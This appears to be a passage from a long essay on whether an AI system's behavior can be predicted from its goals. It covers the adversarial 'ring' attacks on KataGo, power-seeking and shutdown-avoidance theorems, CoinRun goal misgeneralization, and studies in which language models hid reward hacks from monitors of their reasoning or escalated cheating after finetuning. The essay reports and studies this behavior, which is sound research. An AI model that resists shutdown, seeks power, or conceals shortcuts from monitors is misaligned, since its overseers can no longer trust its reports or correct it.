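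Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the experiments do not show that every capable system has a weakness this severe. But Go should have been a favorable case for robustness, because players have a limited set of moves and the programs learn by competing. Training the ring adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo and required free access to a copy of the network, though once someone has found an attack, others can use it without repeating the search.

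The problem apparently persisted in 2026. That August, Ke Jie, a leading Chinese player who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said people could now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to play badly. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke described making chaotic moves that the program follows passively until it is worn down, which he said can work even if the program starts with nine extra stones. Ke also claimed this method would certainly have beaten AlphaGo. He never had the chance to try it, but Wang and colleagues note that another team's adversary won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, at 800 visits.

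Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, apparently without any such trick. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) explains that the terms favored Shin. He began each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. After losing the first game, Shin opened the second with a long standard sequence that left less of the board open for KataGo to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026).

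The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) adds that human players do best to avoid fights with such programs. When a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has a good reply. This is the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky describes, and it works well in ordinary play, but a player who relied on it too heavily would never try to capture the ring.

### Whether knowing the goal is enough

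KataGo's training rewarded it for winning, and nothing in these games suggests it had any other goal. Observers who knew this still expected the wrong results because they overestimated how well it played in unusual positions. With other AI systems, it may also be unclear what the goal is or whether the system has one.

Yudkowsky and Wolfram argued about this for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. According to the description of the episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (MLST, 2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, mainly because it may develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged some risk but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears.

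*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by a listener who largely sides with Yudkowsky, gives a fuller account. Wolfram spent a long time on what it means for a machine to "want" something and whether the word wrongly treats machines as people. He later accepted a more abstract description of systems that steer toward goals, and suggested that accidental quirks in training could give an AI at least one unintended subgoal. But he did not share the intuition that an arbitrary goal would be deadly if pursued intelligently enough. In the listener's account, he seemed to think possible goals were like the possible shapes of mollusk shells, each of which ends up with some role in its environment.

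New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) notes that Wolfram also returned repeatedly to computational irreducibility. If there is no shortcut to finding out what a system will do, a statement of its goal leaves out details that may matter. His experiments support this concern, since some of the automata he evolved to grow triangles added a "hat" instead.

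Yudkowsky's best reply is the example of Deep Blue. Even if there is no shortcut to working out its moves, an observer can predict that it will beat a weak player, because its programmers designed and tested it to win. Irreducibility limits what we can work out from the mechanism, but this prediction relies on other evidence. An observer also may not need to know an agent's exact goal, since many goals could favor some of the same subgoals, such as gathering resources. The listener argues that we can set aside what the AI wants or experiences and ask only whether we would like the outcomes it steers toward.

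Wolfram could answer that Deep Blue is too easy a case. Its programmers wrote down the objective, the rules of chess limit what it can do, and anyone can check who won. AI systems that learn from data and act in the wider world usually lack all three advantages. KataGo had them, and people still found opponents that beat it when it was expected to win. Yudkowsky's argument still holds if the agent is competent in the situations that matter, but that competence has to be shown separately. Later versions of KataGo show that greater strength in ordinary play does not guarantee it.

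Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more basic difficulty, the prediction problem. They claim that we can know a system's goal only if we can already predict the system. If so, we cannot start with the goal and derive predictions from it. For example, "win at Go" and "win at Go against opponents who play normally" fit KataGo's ordinary games equally well. The two goals imply different behavior only when an opponent plays strangely, so an observer who picks the first goal has already made a prediction about those games.

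Examining the system's internals may not remove the difficulty. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that tests of behavior and tests of internal states both have to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it.

People often infer a goal from a few observations and then use it to predict many more. Someone who has watched a strong chess player win ten games can expect the player to take an undefended queen in the eleventh, even in a position that neither of them has seen before. Scientists reason the same way when they infer a law from some experiments and apply it to others. This reasoning assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones in the relevant ways, but does not require knowing the answers in advance.

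This reply fails for the medical system that Bellot and colleagues describe, because the system's past behavior does not rule out either treatment for the new patients. The reply is stronger when there is evidence other than behavior. Deep Blue's programmers could tell that it was trying to win without watching it play, because they had written its search for winning positions.

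## The theorem that most objectives favor keeping options open

An observer can predict some of an agent's actions without knowing its goal if nearly every goal it might have would lead to those actions. For example, most people look after their wallets, whatever they plan to buy.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more games. It will try to get more energy and matter, because these help with almost any task. It will also protect its goal from changes, because a robot that stopped caring about chess would play less of it. Omohundro allows for a few exceptions.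 For instance, an agent might deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge, even if revenge would set back its other goals, and letting others know about it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would find some of the same intermediate goals useful, such as survival and acquiring resources, and so would probably pursue them. The chess robot makes this plausible, but one example cannot show how many goals favor survival or how strongly they favor it.

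### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem about finite Markov decision processes. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

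Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to an end state, where it stays forever. Going right takes it to a hub, from which it can move to any of three other end states and stay there. The agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited time, so the states it only passes through don't affect the average, and it heads for the end state with the highest reward. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. The agent therefore goes right with probability 3/4. With $k$ end states beyond the hub, the probability is $k/(k+1)$, or 99% when $k = 99$.

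The theorem replaces the random draw with a count. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. In six of these, the 10 is on the left, and in the other 18 it is beyond the hub. Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function $R$ its orbit. Going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if every orbit satisfies

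$$\#\{R' \text{ in the orbit}: \text{only right is optimal}\} \;\geq\; \#\{R' \text{ in the orbit}: \text{only left is optimal}\}.$$

The general result covers environments far more complicated than a fork. In the long run, each policy settles into some pattern of visits, such as staying in one state or alternating between two. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of these patterns, and suppose that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns $D'$ into part of $D$. Suppose also that no other pattern that could be optimal shares a state with those in $D$ or $D'$. Then for most reward functions, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in $D$ as in $D'$. The proof takes any reward function that favors $D'$ and swaps the rewards of the paired states, which gives a reward function that favors $D$. Different reward functions remain different after the swap,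 so at least as many favor $D$ as favor $D'$.

Shutdown is an important special case. If it is a single state that the agent can never leave, and there are several other states where the agent could stay forever, then for most reward functions the policies with the highest average reward avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to a moment in Pac-Man when going left means immediate death and going in other directions leaves thousands of possible long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's actual score.

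Turner and colleagues also define a state's power as the reward that an optimal agent could earn from it, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state $s$, when each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over already being in $s$, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If all rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1, the left end state has a power of 1/2. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards. Most reward functions usually favor the action that leads to more power, but Turner and colleagues describe an environment where most of them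 don't.

The preference for the hub depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares the left end state with the hub, so it is equally likely to go either way. A farsighted agent will probably go right, but each of the four end states is only 25% likely, so the count is a poor guide to where it will end up. With Deep Blue, observers could expect a win but couldn't predict the moves that would lead to it.

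### Agents that are not optimal

Practical agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument applies to a much larger class of agents than optimal ones. A decision-making procedure has adjustable settings, such as the reward function. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$, if a particular rearrangement of the settings makes $B$ more likely than $A$ whenever $A$ was more likely before.

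They illustrate this with three outcomes in Pac-Man: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these in every order gives six utility functions. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, because swapping death's value with either fruit's turns a function that ranks death highest into one that ranks that fruit highest. In general, if $n$ different swaps each turn every setting that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$, and no two swaps produce the same setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings favor $B$ as favor $A$. At the fork, $n$ is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

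The result does not require the agent to choose well. An agent that always headed for the end state with the *lowest* reward would also go right for 18 of the 24 arrangements, as would one with some other consistent preference, such as for the second-highest reward. The theorem does not apply to an agent that goes left whatever its settings are, because no rearrangement can change its choice.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training. A training method is retargetable if changing the outcomes that designers reward changes the outcomes that the trained agent brings about. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, since a method is more useful if designers can direct it at many tasks. If so, improving the methods would strengthen the tendency to keep options open.

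This version does not assume that a trained agent tries to maximize its reward. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that reward changes an agent during training but does not ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment, and he regrets rejecting this criticism when another researcher first made it.

### Dividing the world into states

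Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the count depends on how the model represents shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. At the fork, replacing the left end state with nine Dreamland states would reduce the probability of going right from 3/4 to 3/12, or 1/4.

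Thorstad thinks this leaves two possibilities. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could solve the shutdown problem by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its basis.

The count can still be justified by an independent reason to think the agent could value the states differently. If all nine states in Dreamland always have the same reward, they act as a single state, and the agent again goes right with probability 3/4. If the three end states beyond the hub always have the same reward, the probability is only 1/2. An observer therefore has to know which differences could matter to the agent, which is already partial knowledge of its objective.

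Another difficulty is that designers do not pick reward functions at random. If they train 95 out of 100 agents to prefer the left end state, 95 will go left, no matter how many rearrangements of the reward function favor the hub. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

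Thorstad illustrates the problem with a person deciding whether to help an old lady cross the street or rob her. Swapping the values the person places on the two outcomes would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements of these values that favor crime without making crime any more likely. Thorstad argues that a capable AI system that has learned from extensive data would similarly be unlikely to end up with most of the possible values. As evidence, he reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do as an agent.

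Even an agent that finds power useful may not go to great lengths to get it. Thorstad notes that money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems do not prove this.

### How strong the preference is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. These desires are about complete ways the world could go, including what Sia itself does, so Sia might prefer continuing to calculate digits of π to pausing to seize more resources. In any single decision between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one preserves its life and the other ends it.

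Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with more certain consequences, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. He illustrates the last with a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. If there are five prizes and Sia values each independently, it will pass up the first with probability 4/5. This is the same calculation as at the fork, so Gallow and Turner agree about the example.

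They disagree about whether this amounts to seeking power or survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A preference for having more choices can therefore make an agent risk its life.

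The bias toward keeping desires is the closest to Omohundro's argument. Suppose that Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. If it keeps its desires, Sia can choose the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this part of the thesis in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

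Gallow also stresses that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Someone choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. The probability of 3/4 at the fork is high because the agent has only two first moves. If it had hundreds, a bias could make one move several times as likely as any other and still leave it improbable.

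In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a stronger version of the thesis. In his model, an option's power depends on which lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns probabilities to the possible final outcomes. An agent that dies can no longer influence anything, so it gets only one lottery. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, but it can also choose others. Tarsney proves that when one set of lotteries contains another, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set also allows an improvement on every lottery in the smaller one, whatever the agent values, the agent will choose the larger set with probability 1. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set.

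Tarsney's results differ from Gallow's because Tarsney lets two paths lead to exactly the same outcome. For Gallow, surviving and then doing nothing is a different world from dying, and Sia may care about the difference. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, in which case no choice is certain. But he suggests that an observer who knows nothing about the agent should think it just as likely to like seeking power, so the bias could remain.

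He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. With four possible outcomes, for example, suppose that the agent must pick one of these options:

- It can rule out one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other three equally likely.
- It can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

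Suppose an agent can either rule out one of four outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 will rule out the fourth, because this gives an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 will raise the probability of that outcome, because this gives an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. An observer therefore can't tell which option gives more useful power without knowing how many of the outcomes the agent values.

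This problem mostly disappears if one option gives the agent nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals then favor that option unless it requires a very large sacrifice or the alternative is already very good. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI system with a good chance of taking control than that of one in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives.

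*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute over random goals by treating the possibility of a human override as a disadvantage for the agent, whatever its goal. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing which way a pressure pushes an agent, but not how strongly, gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### What an agent's abilities show about its knowledge

The results so far predict behavior from the environment without knowing the agent's goal. By contrast, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use its choices to work out how its environment behaves.

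The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

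The observer learns the probabilities by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Imagine a lever that sometimes opens a hatch. The observer tells the agent to do one of the following:

- Press a red button, and then have the hatch open on at most 30 of the next 100 pulls.
- Press a blue button, and then have it open on more than 30.

A competent agent presses the button for whichever result is more likely. The observer repeats this with different thresholds. If the agent switches from blue to red at about 70, the hatch opens on roughly 70% of pulls. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, because near the true value both results are about equally likely and the wrong choice barely lowers its chance of being right.

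Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and let $\hat{P}$ be the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that, for $n > 1$,

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 1/2 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.0075 for 10,001 steps. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the bound for 10,001 steps is about 0.022. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of 101 steps could give an estimate that is off by 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself.

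The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately. They tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve goals with more steps.

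*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that see only part of their environment, and to randomness. The original theorem does not cover the fork or any other environment with a permanent shutdown state, because the agent could not leave that state.

Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer who recovers the model and knows the agent's goal can still work out which actions are likely to succeed. But the model describes the environment in which the agent is competent, and may not show how that environment would respond to a change. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments can require knowledge of cause and effect that achieving new goals in the same environment does not. The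 medical system that Bellot and colleagues describe lacked this kind of knowledge about its new patients.

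## CoinRun: an agent that learned a different goal from the one rewarded

The agents that Richens and colleagues study accept any goal an observer gives them. Designers more often train an agent on a single reward and hope it learns to pursue whatever earns that reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that scored well in training but competently pursued a different goal in slightly different surroundings.

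Their main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practice on many different ones and cannot succeed by memorizing a few.

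Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with only the screen's pixels as input. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach and let it play without further training. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents from repeated training runs did the same.

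The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. The agent earns little reward in the new situation because it keeps acting capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. An agent that had lost its capabilities would die or get stuck instead. To make the difference precise, the researchers compare two explanations of a run $\tau$. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule with no goal. A low-scoring agent has misgeneralized its goal if, on average,

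$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau),$$

where the two sides are the probabilities of the run under each explanation. They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid with artificial runs. If both explanations start out equally likely, a run that heads straight for the goal's old location has a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. A run that wanders at random from an unfamiliar starting point has a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

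### How often the agent got the coin

Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A character running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An observer who saw only the success rate could easily conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin and often failing.

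Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it 55.5% of the time in the randomized levels, it loses only 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%, of its reward. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position in every level, but over a smaller range. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

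Variety helped more slowly in another game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top-right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained the mouse with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always found it. The mouse's behavior improved as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large. Knowing that training included some variety is therefore not enough to predict which goal an agent will learn.

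### Why the reward does not settle the goal

Let $R$ be a reward for getting the coin and $R'$ an equal reward for reaching the end of the level. In the original training levels the two always coincide, so every run earns the same under both:

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau) \quad \text{for every training run } \tau.$$

The training algorithm changes the network in response to the rewards, whatever the designers call them, so it would have made exactly the same changes if the designers had wanted an agent that runs to the end of the level. The rewards rule out goals that do badly in training, but they can't distinguish between goals that do equally well. For the same reason, counting reward functions, as the power-seeking theorems do, is not the same as counting the goals that trained agents will have.

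Which goal the agent learns then depends on its network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that involve simpler features than the intended goal or provide feedback more often. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

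This gives an observer some idea of what to expect, but it may not identify the goal in advance. In one maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which gave no reason to expect it to follow color rather than shape. When they then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow color.

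An agent can also learn a substitute goal that does not match the reward perfectly. In another game, an agent collects keys, each of which can open one chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

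Inspecting the CoinRun agent's internals could also have misled an observer. Its training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to seek the coin or the wall.

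### Inferring a goal from behavior

The permeable wall distinguished two possible goals because they called for different moves. Such a test assumes that the agent is reasonably good at pursuing its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without that assumption.

They describe an agent, in their case a person, as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer already knows the whole policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs where $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$.

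The CoinRun agent's behavior, for example, fits an agent that aims for the end of the level and plans well. It also fits one that aims for the coin but always plans as if the coin were at the end, and one that aims to avoid the end but plans as badly as possible.

We might expect the simplest explanation of a policy to be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest description of the policy takes $K$ bits. If a pair produces the policy, a short extra program of $c$ bits can compute the policy from the pair's description by applying the planner to the reward. Any such pair therefore takes at least $K - c$ bits to describe.

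Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always returns $\pi$. Another combines a reward of 1 for doing exactly what $\pi$ does, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Building either pair from the policy takes only a few more bits, say $d$, so its total length is at most $K + d$. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases can be shorter than these by at most $c + d$ bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will be longer.

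We cannot distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior. If we reverse the sign of the reward and also make the planner negate any reward it receives, the policy stays the same, and describing both changes takes very little extra code. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct planner and reward have the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that defining these is an open problem.

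Their result is a greater obstacle to helping an agent than to predicting its actions. The observer already knows the whole policy, so every suitable pair predicts the same actions. But the pairs differ on what would be good for the agent and what it would do if it planned better. For instance, an agent that wanted the coin but misjudged where it was would collect more coins if it planned better, while one that wanted to reach the end would not.

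Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's reward or planner that observation alone cannot supply. For an AI system, knowing how people built it can supply some of them. Training on rewards tends to produce agents that earn more reward, so it would be surprising if the CoinRun agent were planning as badly as possible. But the training record does not help an observer decide whether the agent's goal is the coin or the end of the level.

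### When past behavior rules out an action

Bellot and colleagues make strong assumptions of this kind and work out how much an observer can predict from them. They assume that the agent chooses optimally and that its objective, a utility between 0 and 1, is known. They also assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. The model correctly predicts the effects of every action in training. The observer can see those effects but does not know the model.

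Now suppose that someone intervenes in the environment to fix a variable at a particular value, and that the agent knows this. In the simplest version, a fraction $q$ of the training cases already had that value, whichever action the agent took. In those cases, action A had an average utility of $a$ and action B an average utility of $b$. The intervention changes nothing in these cases, so the agent must expect the same results as before. In the other cases the variable takes a new value, and the training data do not restrict what the agent expects. At worst for A, the agent expects a utility of 0 from A and 1 from B in all of them. Its estimate of A's advantage over B is therefore at least

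$$qa - \big(qb + (1-q)\big) = q(a-b) - (1-q).$$

If this is positive, the agent will prefer A under every model that fits the data, so the observer can rule out B. If it is negative, the agent would prefer B under some model that fits the data. The paper's full condition also covers agents that observe something about each case before acting, and variables that depend on the action.

The medical system shows that this condition is hard to meet. In training, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug will maintain in the new patients. Among them, treatment 1 worked every time and treatment 0 worked half the time. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the lower bound on treatment 0's advantage is 0.4 × (−0.5) − 0.6 = −0.8. The system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage may therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer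 cannot rule out either treatment.

With these success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure. If half or fewer had it, no difference in success rates would be large enough to rule out treatment 0. In CoinRun, no training level had a coin in the middle, so $q$ is 0 and the formula rules out nothing.

The bounds become narrower if the agent is also competent in environments where someone has already fixed some of the variables, or if the observer knows that certain hidden factors are absent. But if the agent learns only that a variable has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much training data there is.

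Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. In their example, the two bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88 if the medical system's beliefs about its training patients can be slightly wrong. If an agent responds only to differences larger than some threshold, one action's advantage over another must exceed that threshold before the observer can rule out the other.

The most important case for CoinRun is an agent that has learned a substitute for the intended goal. Suppose the medical system maximizes its own measure of health instead of the official one. Suppose also that when a patient is healthy by the official measure, the patient is healthy by the system's measure at least 90% of the time. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, so we can't infer anything about the system's choice from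 past behavior.

Even if the system's measure counted every healthy patient as healthy, the observer could not rule out a treatment, because the measure might also count every unhealthy patient as healthy. The system would then have no reason to prefer either treatment. The observer also needs to know how the system scores failures. Someone observing the CoinRun agent has the same problem, because training never showed how the agent would value reaching the end without a coin.

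### Unforeseen effects of rewards on language models

Changing the reward has also had unexpected effects on large language models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a training run in which the grading process had access to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. Google wanted to estimate how training directly on this text affects reward hacking, which means using shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task as intended.

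Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements showing that during training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model for those terms would have thought that hacking was becoming less common.

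This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Hiding a shortcut differs from goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it, because it helps a model earn more reward, whereas the CoinRun agent earned little in the new levels. But as in CoinRun, the training left two possibilities open. A model that loses points when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can take fewer shortcuts or write less about them, and we can't predict from the penalty alone how much it will do of each.

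Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such effects follow from the incentives in training. Suppose breaking a safety rule earns a model 10 extra points, and a monitor catches 10% of violations and deducts 50 points for each. The average penalty is then 5 points per violation, less than the 10 gained, so training favors violations. More training can make this worse by improving the model's ability to evade the monitor. Separate training in following rules may not be enough, since a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to follow the rules only during the rule-following training. Someone who knew the rewards and the monitor's weaknesses could use this argument to predict which way training would push a model, but not how far.

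The forum post *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect in openly available models trained on tasks that they could cheat on. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs. Models in those runs still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The post calls this surprising. Models trained without the penalty showed more misaligned behavior in other tests, so the penalty may also have had some benefit.

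Training on examples can leave a goal just as uncertain as training on rewards. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. These examples fit both "cheat when it does little harm" and "cheat whenever it works". After training, successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In another test, the examples involved no oversight, and successful cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which may have made it easier for the behavior to spread between them. Newer models may also behave differently, as Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

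## Flight software and neural networks: proofs by abstract interpretation

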